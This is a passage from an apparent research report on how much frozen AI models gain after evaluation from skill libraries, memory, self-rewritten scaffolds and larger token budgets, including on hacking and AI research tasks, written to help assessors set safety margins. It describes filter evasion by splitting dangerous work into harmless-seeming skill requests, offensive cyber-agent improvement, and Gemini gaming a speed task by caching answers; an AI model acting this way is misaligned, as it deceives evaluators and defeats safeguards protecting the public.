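An evaluator who wants to include later gains in the test might let Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite practise and write its own skills. They would measure a gain of about 24 points on the unpractised task types. With GPT-5.4's library, the gain is 53 points, so the evaluator would miss more than half of what the model can gain, despite meeting the standards of the previous section.

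The benefit was lopsided. GPT-5.4 reached 51.7% on the unpractised types with gpt-oss-120b's library, compared with 1.7% with no skills and 80.6% with its own library. So self-practice may give a fair estimate for the strongest model of its day, but that estimate becomes too low once another model can write it a better library. Moll and colleagues ran each of these transfers only three times. GPT-5.4 had no initial advantage on this benchmark, where it scored below Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite without skills, but it was better at writing down what it had learned.

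However, having a strong model write the skills isn't enough without the test for each skill. When GPT-5.4 used the five rival methods to write notes or skills for the same two models, neither model scored above 35% on the unpractised types.

A model can also benefit from lessons that another model has stored. After the bank experiment, Tablan and colleagues froze the stores that Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 had built from corrections, and let each model read the other's. Sonnet's store raised Mistral's success rate by 22.4 percentage points, to 28.9%, and Mistral's store raised Sonnet's by 6.6 points, to 31.4%.

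Tablan and colleagues compare the 28.9% Mistral scored with Sonnet's notes to the 17.0% it averaged while writing its own. Its score of about 24% on its fourth attempt is a fairer comparison, so Sonnet's notes added about five points more than its own did. Both sets of notes contained corrections for the same tasks the models were tested on, which helps explain why a much weaker model's notes were useful to Sonnet.

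The difference between the two directions seems to come from how many tasks each store covered that the other model had never solved unaided. Sonnet had solved 49 such tasks while building its store, and with its notes Mistral succeeded in about 31% of its attempts at them. Mistral's store covered only seven such tasks, and Sonnet succeeded in about 32% of its attempts at those with Mistral's notes. If that pattern holds, notes from a model that has solved more tasks will help other models on more tasks, even if the notes are no better written.

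The strongest model doesn't always produce the most useful skills. When Tang and colleagues swapped skills between models, Gemma 4 31B scored 73.1% on a mathematics benchmark with skills from Qwen 3.5 4B, compared with 56.7% with its own. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that weaker models' runs were a better source of transferable skills than stronger models' runs. Skills built from several models' runs together did best, with 73.1% accuracy compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from any single model. Both results conflict with the asymmetry in GRASP, and the reason isn't clear. They still don't make the self-practice test adequate, because in each case a model could do better with help from other models than with its own experience alone.

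### Borrowed skills that do harm

Transferred skills can also make a model much worse. The same Qwen 3.5 4B wrote spreadsheet skills that cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. The small model had learned to write its code one line at a time to avoid errors. Gemini could have written a complete script, but it followed the skills and often ran out of steps. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which copying one model's memory directly to another made the second model score lower than it did with no memory.

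Skills from strong models can fail in the opposite way, by leaving out steps that a strong model would take without being told. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models published skills that had helped a strong model. Scores fell in six of eight set-ups. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, dropped from 48.0% to 39.5% on spreadsheet tasks.

Lan and colleagues then had a strong model compare successful runs with the weaker model's runs and write the missing steps into the skill. With the rewritten skills, all eight set-ups scored higher than they had without skills. The median gain was about five points, but GPT-4.1-mini went from 15.5% to 48.5% on the spreadsheet tasks. Some skills may not need rewriting for a weaker model. In *SkillAdam* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini used skills refined with GPT-5.5 and reached, on average, 81% of the larger model's score. This figure doesn't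 show how much the skills helped, because it includes what the smaller model would have scored without them.

Skill libraries transfer less well when the interface changes. GRASP libraries moved well between the two versions of MedAgentBench, which use the same format for tool calls. On a third medical benchmark with a different format, gpt-oss-120b fell from 51.5% without skills to 47.2% and 45.7% with the two borrowed libraries, because they led it to write malformed calls. Even a change of user can make skills harmful. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, skills for handling PDF files raised scores by 6 to 12 points in the professional role that produced them and lowered scores by 5 to 8 points in another.

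These failures are a good reason not to expect large gains from the skills an agent happens to find. They are a weaker reason to reduce the allowance for deliberate misuse, because someone with practice tasks and a way to check results can discard skills that hurt performance, just as they can delete bad notes. This is much harder when attempts are slow, expensive or hard to check.

### Authors that do not exist yet

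A model released after an assessment may write better skills for the assessed model than any author available at the time. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and the version of GPT-5.4 that Moll and colleagues used to write skills for it dates from March 2026. An evaluator who tested gpt-oss-120b at its release could have let it practise for weeks and hired experts to write skills, but could not have tried the library that later raised its score on unpractised tasks to 77.8%.

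The gap in release dates between the model that writes a skill and the model that uses it can be much longer than seven months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported, a model released a year after the assessment will have a time horizon about ten times as long. It will have solved tasks that no model could solve at the time of the assessment, and people could give older models any procedures it writes for those tasks.

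Skills written by a newer model could make an old model more dangerous when the newer one has filters that block dangerous requests and the old one runs on the user's own computer with no filters. A user might get the newer model to write skills for scanning networks or planning laboratory work, each harmless enough to pass the filters, and then run the old model with those skills on a task that the newer one would refuse. None of these experiments tests this, and good filters might catch it. For many purposes, anyone with access to the newer model would just use that, and the old model's inherited skills would add nothing to the danger. Still, the allowance for a model with public weights depends partly on the safeguards of other companies' future models.

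Skills written by a stronger model may not help a weaker one, because the weaker model still has to carry out the procedure. On questions about long financial documents, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 30.2% without skills and 25.4% with skills from a much larger Qwen model. According to Tang and colleagues, small models lost track of the search instructions in the long text. Lan and colleagues similarly think better instructions can supply missing steps but do little to make up for an ability the model lacks.

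An evaluator can look for that limit now by having someone who already knows how to do the test tasks write the best skills they can, then checking whether the model can follow them. METR's guidelines advise against such task-specific help in an ordinary test, but it is appropriate here because a later model may be able to supply the same knowledge. If the model still fails, there is less reason to expect that a better author would help. The evaluator should rewrite the skills to address the model's mistakes before drawing that conclusion. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, a skill that had lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by more than eight points raised it once someone had spelled out the missing steps.

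## Gains from scaffolds that agents rewrite

A skill library gives an agent new procedures, but the program that runs the agent stays the same. With a self-edited scaffold, a model rewrites that program too. Researchers often call the scaffold a harness and the search for a better one harness evolution. Each changed version attempts a development set of tasks, and versions that do well enough become starting points for more changes.

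The best-known example comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for a real coding agent, so the Darwin version tests each change instead:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of the working agents it has produced so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
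3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, the most promising agents attempt 200 in all.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score and n is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that scores 50% starts with a weight of 0.5, which drops to 0.05 once nine working agents have been made from it. An agent that scores 20% and hasn't been built on yet has almost the same weight, so the search sometimes returns to weak agents. This seems to help, because the system reached 39.7% on the main benchmark instead of 50.0% when it always built on its top scorer.

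On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real Python bugs that Xu and colleagues used to test memory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, o3-mini did the tasks while Claude edited the scaffold's code, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The SWE-bench score still reached 39.0% when the original agent made every edit, so much of the gain didn't depend on the agent getting better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the idea by letting the agent also rewrite the procedure that generates its later versions.

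The evolved scaffolds helped other models unevenly. With the SWE-bench scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% to 59.5% on that benchmark, and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the Polyglot scaffold raised the two Claude models by only 1.3 and 1.2 points on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues say these improvements generalise across models, which overstates gains that small. When each scaffold was tested on the other benchmark, the SWE-bench scaffold doubled the Polyglot score to 28.9%, while the Polyglot scaffold raised the SWE-bench score only to 24.5%.

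*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) uses a simpler loop in which the best agent so far always makes the next edit. Agents are ranked half on benchmark score and half on cost and speed. Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, an agent that mostly ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Its score on competitive programming rose only from 65% to 71%, and it improved little on difficult mathematics and science questions. o3-mini alone scored 87% on the mathematics questions and 79% on the science questions, while the agent built around it averaged 76% across both. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's crude reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

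### How much engineers had already built

Rises of 30 and 36 points would use up most safety margins, but both runs started from scores well below what the model could already reach. Anthropic had scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified with the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a short prompt and two tools, one to run commands and one to edit files. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent also had two such tools, but its editing tool could only overwrite a whole file. Anthropic had tried several editing methods and found that replacing a specific piece of text was the most reliable, a method the Darwin Gödel Machine later found on its own.

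An assessor can correct for a weak start by comparing the final score with the best scaffold people had built for that model:

Excess = final score − score of the best human-built scaffold, with the same model and tasks

OpenHands was the best open-source scaffold that SWE-bench's maintainers had checked. It scored 51.0% on the 200 tasks used to test the Darwin Gödel Machine, 1 point more than the Darwin Gödel Machine did. On all 500 tasks, OpenHands scored 53.0%, which matches the Self-Improving Coding Agent's score on its 50 tasks. The second comparison is rough because a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points.

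An assessor who had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands would therefore have needed no allowance for either search. An assessor who had instead used the Darwin Gödel Machine's first scaffold would have underestimated what the model could already do by about 30 points, and the easiest way to correct that is to test with a better scaffold.

Models can also score higher than they do with the best open-source scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine beat Aider, a human-built agent, by a wide margin, but the comparison used the same tasks that were used to select the winning agent from the search.

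Later systems that started from higher scores gained less. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists HarnessFix, which repairs a scaffold using records of its runs, and Live-SWE-agent, which builds tools as it works. The table compares their results on SWE-bench Verified, or subsets of it, with those of the two earlier systems. The last column gives the normalised gain, which Asawa and colleagues used for memory.

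| System | Start | Final | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 17.0% | 53.0% | 36.0 | 43% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 38% |
| HarnessFix | 45.3% | 57.3% | 12.0 | 22% |
| Live-SWE-agent | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 | 16% |

This evidence is only suggestive because the systems differ in method as well as starting score. But the gains also shrink as a share of the room for improvement, so a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the pattern.

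### Lucky winners and overfitted scaffolds

Picking the highest-scoring of many versions of an agent can show a gain even if all of them are equally good. Suppose 20 versions each have a 40% chance of solving any task, and each attempts 50 tasks once. Each score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, or about 53%. That apparent gain of 13 points would, on average, disappear on a rerun.

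The Self-Improving Coding Agent's scores were about this noisy. They went from 44% to 27% to 53% in three successive versions. The headline result is the highest of 16 scores, and the final version scored 51%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, evaluated agents repeatedly to separate luck from improvement. The top-scoring agent did not have the largest average gain in any of their four pools.

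A scaffold can also overfit the search tasks, so that its gain is real on those tasks but much smaller on others. Rerunning the same tasks reveals whether a scaffold won by luck, but not whether it overfitted. Testing on held-out tasks, which played no part in the search, corrects for both problems. The table compares scores on the search tasks with scores on a wider or separate set.

| Search | Score on the search tasks | Score on the wider or separate set |
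|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot | 38.0% | 30.7% |
| DarwinX on command-line tasks | 100% | 68.3% |
| Recursive self-evolution without held-out selection | 100% | 66.7% |

The first row probably understates the problem, since the full Polyglot benchmark includes the search tasks. In the second row, from *DarwinX* (2026), the score on the search tasks had risen from 50.5%. A version merged from several specialists did best on the new tasks, ahead of the version that best fitted the search tasks. The merged version also beat Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

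The third row comes from *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026). The system scored 67.3% on the test when it kept only changes that helped on separate validation tasks, and 66.7% without that check. A standard agent scored 63.6%, so the true gain was under four points in both cases. The check added little to the test score, but it would have kept the developers from believing that the agent had solved everything.

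For its held-out test, *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) sets tasks aside before the search begins, freezes the agent's memory, skills and scaffold while it attempts them, and uses none of the results to make later changes. A proper held-out test must also come after the winner is chosen. If an evaluator runs ten finalists on the held-out tasks and reports the best score, luck will inflate that score again.

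The held-out tasks should also be new examples of the work that worries the assessor, rather than tasks from other fields. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks in each training batch, so that a change to the harness has to work for all of them. This makes sense for a general assistant, but someone who wants an agent for one kind of attack doesn't care whether it gets worse at everything else.

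Even new tasks may not represent later conditions. *AEL* (2026) ran one evolving agent five times on an investment task, then scored each result on a later period by its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. Two runs reverted to dividing the money equally and scored 0.69. The three runs with evolved strategies scored 0.83, 0.50 and −0.32.

### What remains after stricter tests

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most reason to doubt these gains. It tested a published method that rewrites an agent's prompts, tools, skills and memory, running it for five rounds on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. When the method was told whether each attempt passed the task's tests, the average score for a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, even on the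 tasks used for the rewriting. Without that information, the average fell slightly, and GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. On separate tasks, the method showed little sign of a general improvement.

With the original scaffold, the agents solved 82.0% of tasks when they had five attempts and could keep any that passed, compared with 79.0% across the five rounds of scaffold changes. So an evaluator who lets the model make several attempts may already have measured most of the gain from searching for a better scaffold, though a better scaffold also helps when nobody can check the answers.

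*HarnessBank* (2026) reports better results under strict conditions. It evolved scaffolds for a frozen Qwen model on seven benchmarks, picked each winner on training tasks, and scored it once on sealed test tasks. Six gains were statistically significant, and in all six cases the chance of solving a task within three attempts also rose, by 5.5% to 15.4%. The paper presents this as evidence that the new scaffolds let the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before. But three attempts are too few to show this, because a task that the model solves once in 20 tries with the old scaffold will usually go unsolved in all three.

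In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 attempts per task. On a test of predicting criminal charges, an evolved scaffold raised gpt-oss-20b's single-attempt score by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of the much larger gpt-oss-120b in a basic scaffold. But with 64 attempts, the gain shrank to 3 points and the larger model was 4 points ahead. The evolved scaffold had mostly made the small model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

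The agents had more room to improve on tasks that involved searching for information. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, Qwen3-8B's original scaffold repeated the question as its second search, and the model never found the right passage in 128 attempts. The evolved scaffold instead searched for a name that the first search had turned up, and the model answered correctly 122 times. Retrying with the original scaffold would not have revealed this ability. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, evolved scaffolds raised the share solved at least once in 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. An evaluator who had allowed for 128 attempts would still have needed to add six to ten percentage points for those tasks.

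The largest gain over a well-engineered scaffold was in games. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents rewrite their scaffolds for each game in ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to adapt to unfamiliar rules. These agents scored 80% higher than agents that kept revising their play in a fixed scaffold with the same budget. On a second set of games, the improvement was 11%. These gains are relative, so they may be only a few points where scores are low. The games also give detailed feedback over many steps, which helps a search for better scaffolds much more than a single pass or fail does.

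### Whether better scaffolds still help recent models

Some researchers think that scaffolds add little to recent models, because developers now train them on long tasks with tools, and the models have learned much of what a scaffold used to supply. METR's small gain from better tools in 2024 was early evidence for this view. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests it more directly. It compares Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial agents that their makers have optimised for their own models, with METR's two standard scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. Triframe has the model suggest several actions at each step and rate them before carrying one out.

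METR resampled its results to see how often each scaffold gave the longer time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and METR thinks that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might make them moderately better at working alone.

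On the other side, Starace ran five recent models in three scaffolds on questions that require web research and reading files. When technical errors counted as failures, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. After Starace removed runs affected by a software bug, the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 points. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

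The 28 points are an upper estimate of what the scaffold's design contributed. The simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference, and Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. Noise would also produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores even if the scaffolds were equally good.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found even larger differences in cost. They analysed a public leaderboard that covers 18 models, often run in more than one scaffold. Some scaffolds built for a particular benchmark reached the same accuracy as a general one for about a hundredth of the price. They compare this with two years of progress in the price of running models. Scaffolds also explained more of the variation in price and performance than models did. Most of these comparisons use the same general scaffold as a baseline,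 and the specialist ones may be overfitted. But someone who can check results can make more attempts when each one is cheaper, so a better scaffold can increase the danger without raising pass@1.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Starace and Gundlach and colleagues show how much a poor scaffold can lower measured performance. METR shows that elaborate commercial products didn't clearly improve on already good scaffolds for software tasks. In comparisons on coding and command-line work, scaffolds that agents rewrite did almost no better than a strong human-built one, and Live-SWE-agent rose about five points from a high start.

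That estimate doesn't carry over to work for which nobody has built a good scaffold. Such work has no score from a human-built scaffold to subtract, and the results on the games suggest that the gain could be much larger. An assessor could run a search for a better scaffold during the assessment and score the result on held-out tasks. As with skills, a newer model might later find a better one. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) gave different models the same resources to improve a scaffold and found clear differences in 7 of 10 pairs of models.

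## Gains on dangerous tasks

Most gains measured so far are in web browsing, customer service and ordinary coding. Capability thresholds apply to other work, mainly hacking, AI research and biology. Of these, hacking has the most direct evidence, including some of the largest gains by frozen models.

### A hacking agent on a $36 budget

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how much an attacker could improve an agent with a little computing time and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with public weights, in a scaffold built for hacking competitions. The agent had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, in each task from InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a contest for high-school students. They removed ten broken tasks and split the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing. The attacker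 could use eight H100 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36.

They tried five ways of improving the agent.

| Method | What changes | Are the weights frozen? | What eight GPU-hours allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The agent starts the same task afresh | Yes | 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| Longer attempts | The agent gets more rounds of commands and replies | Yes | 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
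| Prompt refinement | Notes on each failure go into the next prompt | Yes | 15 attempts |
| Workflow refinement | The model rewrites its scaffold, using the development tasks | Yes | Up to 3 attempts afterwards |
| Self-training | Fine-tuning on the agent's own 33 successful runs | No | Up to 3 attempts afterwards |

Self-training falls outside the allowance, though anyone who has a copy of the weights can do it.

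Prompt refinement produced the largest gain. After each failure, the same model read the log and wrote down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. These notes are in effect a memory store for a single task. Prompt refinement beat plain repetition even though writing the notes left time for only 15 attempts instead of 33.

Wei and colleagues report a gain of more than 40% relative to a baseline success rate of 0.58. This most naturally means a relative increase, which would bring the rate to at least 0.81, a gain of about 23 percentage points. A gain of 40 percentage points would bring it to 0.98, or nearly all of the 36 test tasks. An assessor who treated the 40% as percentage points when setting a safety margin would therefore probably add far too much. The result is only a rough guide to other hacking tasks, because the test set was small and the puzzles were fairly easy.

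The baseline of 0.58 is the success rate for a single attempt, but several published assessments allow more. By Wei and colleagues' count, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30 attempts at each hacking task, OpenAI gave o3 and o4-mini 12, and the British and American government institutes that tested o1 gave it 10. Those scores already include the gain from repetition, so an assessor who starts from one of them only has to add the further gain from notes and scaffold changes, which is less than 23 points. Wei and colleagues recommend that every assessment at least increase the number and length of attempts until the score levels off, and show that it has.

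### Rewriting the scaffold for each target

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain beyond what repeated attempts alone provide, using four newer models with frozen weights. Its system attempts a target, has a model diagnose the failure, and then rewrites the agent's prompts, its handling of tool output and its skill library. Several versions of the agent compete in each generation, and the system stops when one succeeds or after 16 attempts. The table averages the results for the four models. CVE-Bench uses real software flaws, and in its one-day version the agent gets a description of the flaw.

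| Benchmark | One attempt | Best of 16 attempts | Rewritten scaffold, up to 16 attempts | Gain over best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF (competition puzzles) | 19.3% | 25.7% | 38.1% | 12.4 points |
| AutoPenBench (break-in exercises) | 32.4% | 44.7% | 65.9% | 21.2 points |
| CVE-Bench, zero-day | 14.9% | 16.9% | 30.6% | 13.8 points |
| CVE-Bench, one-day | 18.9% | 30.6% | 37.5% | 6.9 points |
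| Average | 21.4% | 29.5% | 43.0% | 13.6 points |

The average gain is nearly 22 points compared with a single attempt, but under 14 compared with 16 attempts. More attempts would probably not have closed the remaining gap, since going from 4 to 16 added only 1.4 points.

On coding tasks, rewritten scaffolds did almost no better than the best ones people had built. On hacking tasks, they scored 14 points higher than the best human-designed agent for each benchmark and model, which averaged 29.0%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the human-designed agents had four attempts. But hacking targets differ from one another much more than coding tasks do, so a scaffold written for one target has an advantage that a general hacking agent can't match.

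Fan and colleagues allowed the single-agent systems they compared only 30 steps per attempt, so longer attempts might have revealed some of the same capability without a new scaffold. They also didn't test whether a scaffold rewritten for one target helps with the next.

One experiment tested whether notes carry over between targets. A method called ACE, which keeps one written playbook for all targets, solved 26.1% of tasks on average, slightly fewer than the plain agent solved in four attempts (28.0%). Keeping a separate playbook for each target worked better. With the model Kimi K2.5 and 16 attempts, this beat plain repetition by 3.6 points on the competition puzzles and 7.5 points on the zero-day flaws, but did 6.1 points worse on the break-in exercises. So most of the large gains in hacking seem to come from working repeatedly on one target, much as the bank agent gained mainly from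 seeing the same tasks again.

### Success signals and second chances

Wei and colleagues explain that hacking suits this kind of improvement because the agent can usually detect when it has succeeded, by finding the flag or gaining access it didn't have before. It can therefore try many approaches and keep the one that works without a person checking each result. Successful attacks can also be very profitable, so an attacker may be willing to pay for many attempts.

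The other condition is that the attacker can reset the target. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can restore it after every failure and start again. But on a live system, failed logins may lock an account, and suspicious requests may get the attacker blocked. Wei and colleagues treat such cases as a single attempt, which rules out both repetition and prompt refinement. The attacker can still make the attempt longer, but in their experiment this stopped helping beyond 40 rounds. The remaining methods, rewriting the scaffold and self-training, take place before the attack and use up most of a small budget.

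An allowance for later gains based on resettable puzzles is likely to be too large for attacks on a live, well-defended network. However, an attacker who can build a good copy of the target can still practise on it. An assessor should therefore ask how closely someone could reproduce the system and how much a failed attempt would reveal to its defenders.

Fan and colleagues add that an agent can't tell from a success signal why an attempt failed. A well-defended service may return nothing useful, so their system spends much of its effort using the log to work out what went wrong. An agent that can recognise success but learns nothing from failure can keep trying, but it has little to write in its notes.

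Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, directly measured the value of a success signal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), six models could submit as many answers as they liked. In one condition the system told them whether each answer was right, and in the other it told them only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with the signal and 9.3 without it. On a software repair benchmark, they added 16.0 points with the signal and 12.7 without it.

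The success signal made no significant difference to success on command-line tasks or research mathematics. A likely reason is that agents could check much of their own work on these tasks by running code. An assessor should therefore count any way the agent can check its own work as a success signal, even if the test never gives it the result.

### Larger token budgets

The amount of text an agent may process in one attempt can matter more than the number of attempts. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average. Each doubling of the budget raised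 the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. At that rate, each doubling of tokens adds about five percentage points.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a change in time horizon, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. This sevenfold increase is larger than the fivefold margin that METR kept for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though METR used software tasks and a 50% success rate. An evaluator who set the lower limit would have underestimated the models by more than most memory systems could add.

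Small token budgets distort results most for the longest tasks, because the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a person would take. A simulated attack on one of AISI's practice networks, a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this network and a simulated industrial control system, and found that performance kept rising with the budget, without a plateau. AISI acknowledges that these practice networks are easier targets than real ones, partly because they lack some security features.

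Running more attempts doesn't fully make up for keeping each one short. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among separate attempts helped most on questions that needed no tools and least on tasks where the agent worked in an environment that kept its state. In such an environment, starting a new attempt discards the progress made in the last one.

These gains don't depend on memory of past tasks, and an evaluator with enough money could have found them during the test, so they belong in the safety margin rather than the allowance. They can still become gains after the test if prices fall. Suppose an evaluator stops at 10 million tokens because of the cost, and the price per token then falls by four-fifths. An attacker can now buy 50 million tokens for what the evaluator spent, and the frozen model can solve tasks that it had too few tokens to finish during the test.

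A model's score can also rise after a test because the developer has changed the model but kept its name. AISI found that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to solve the industrial network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An assessor who counted that improvement as a gain by a frozen model would make the allowance too large.

### Memory within a single break-in

Hacking agents also keep notes during a single long job. Unlike memory of past tasks, these notes start empty each time, but they could show whether forgetting limits the agents.

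The evidence is mixed. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), adding a memory component to an agent running on GPT-5.2 raised its score on one benchmark from 77 to 85. With memory, the agent also compromised 12 machines instead of 11 on a second benchmark, and 4 hosts instead of 3 on a simulated network. The gain on the network depended on remembering login details found earlier in a long attack.

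In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit. They gave a later agent from the same family, running on Claude Opus 4.8, a written record of what it had already examined on three practice machines. The agent broke into all three in every run, with or without the record, so its success rate could not improve. It also never repeated earlier work in a way that the record could have prevented. Lovelace and colleagues point out that testing whether memory helps requires a target that takes long enough to attack that the agent starts to forget.

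They then ran Claude Opus 5 on a longer target without the record. It failed all three times because it kept dividing the same two parts of the system into smaller pieces to examine and seldom tried to break in, not because it had forgotten what it found. The researchers conclude that planning may limit these agents more than memory does. If so, a larger memory store would add little until a new model or scaffold plans better, and might then add much more. But the conclusion rests on three runs with this model and three failures by an older one.

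Skills seem more likely than notes to improve performance on dangerous tasks, at least when someone chooses the skills well, though the main evidence is the few cybersecurity tasks on SkillsBench.

### AI research

Research tasks with a clear score resemble hacking puzzles, because an agent can run an experiment, see whether the number improved and try again. *Beyond Final Scores* tested seven models on 36 such tasks, including improving models and speeding up software. Agents had 2 to 12 hours per task and received a score from 0 to 1 based on their starting point and an expert's solution.

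To test memory, the researchers had each model write lessons from one task it had solved in a category, then try other tasks in that category. Each model attempted the 19 new tasks three times. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose by 0.093, GPT-5.5's by 0.063 and GLM-5.2's by 0.040. Claude Opus 4.7's score hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017.

DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about checking a task's rules and undoing changes that made things worse. Part of the gain was better reliability, since 13 of its 57 runs scored zero without the lessons, compared with none when it had them. But its best score out of three attempts also rose by 0.071 on average, so several attempts without the lessons would not have revealed the full gain.

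Lessons from a stronger model did not work as well as a model's own. GLM-5.2's lessons helped GLM-5.2 but not the weaker LongCat-2.0. GRASP's results with GPT-5.4's skill library suggest the opposite, perhaps because GRASP tested every skill before keeping it, while GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0 received a short file of untested advice.

On one task, Gemini appeared to gain 0.62 after learning from an earlier task to fake the required work. Its program saved the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, so it only appeared to be faster. Assessors need to read the highest-scoring solutions before counting their scores as research ability.

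A rewritten scaffold helped mainly on tasks like those used to revise it. Claude Opus 4.8 revised LongCat's scaffold over four rounds, using three software-speed tasks. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks, by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, and by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 used the new scaffold. Scores did not clearly rise on other kinds of task.

In *Why Solve It Twice?*, Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026) report larger gains with HASTE, a system they built to save skills from machine learning competitions. On 22 past competitions, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 won medals in 9 (40.9%) without saved skills and in 17 (77.3%) by the end of the experiment. However, the researchers reran only the 13 competitions in which the agent had not won a medal. It won medals in 8 of these, and might have won some of them on a second try without saved skills.

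The controlled test used eight competitions, with the same model and time limits in each setup. The agent won medals in all eight when it loaded the relevant skills and in five when it loaded none. But the relevant skills included notes from earlier work on the same competitions, so the test doesn't show how much skills help on a new one. The difference could also be chance, because each setup was run only once. When the agent loaded all 159 skills, it won only five medals, so the irrelevant skills seem to have cancelled the benefit of the relevant ones.

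*MUSE* (2026) gives better evidence that experience can carry over to new tasks, though its evidence comes from scientific coding, which is only part of AI research. An agent wrote correct code for 44.3% of 140 tasks without memory, 62.1% with notes from a different benchmark in the same field, and 66.4% with notes from the benchmark itself. Most of the gain from notes therefore carried over between benchmarks.

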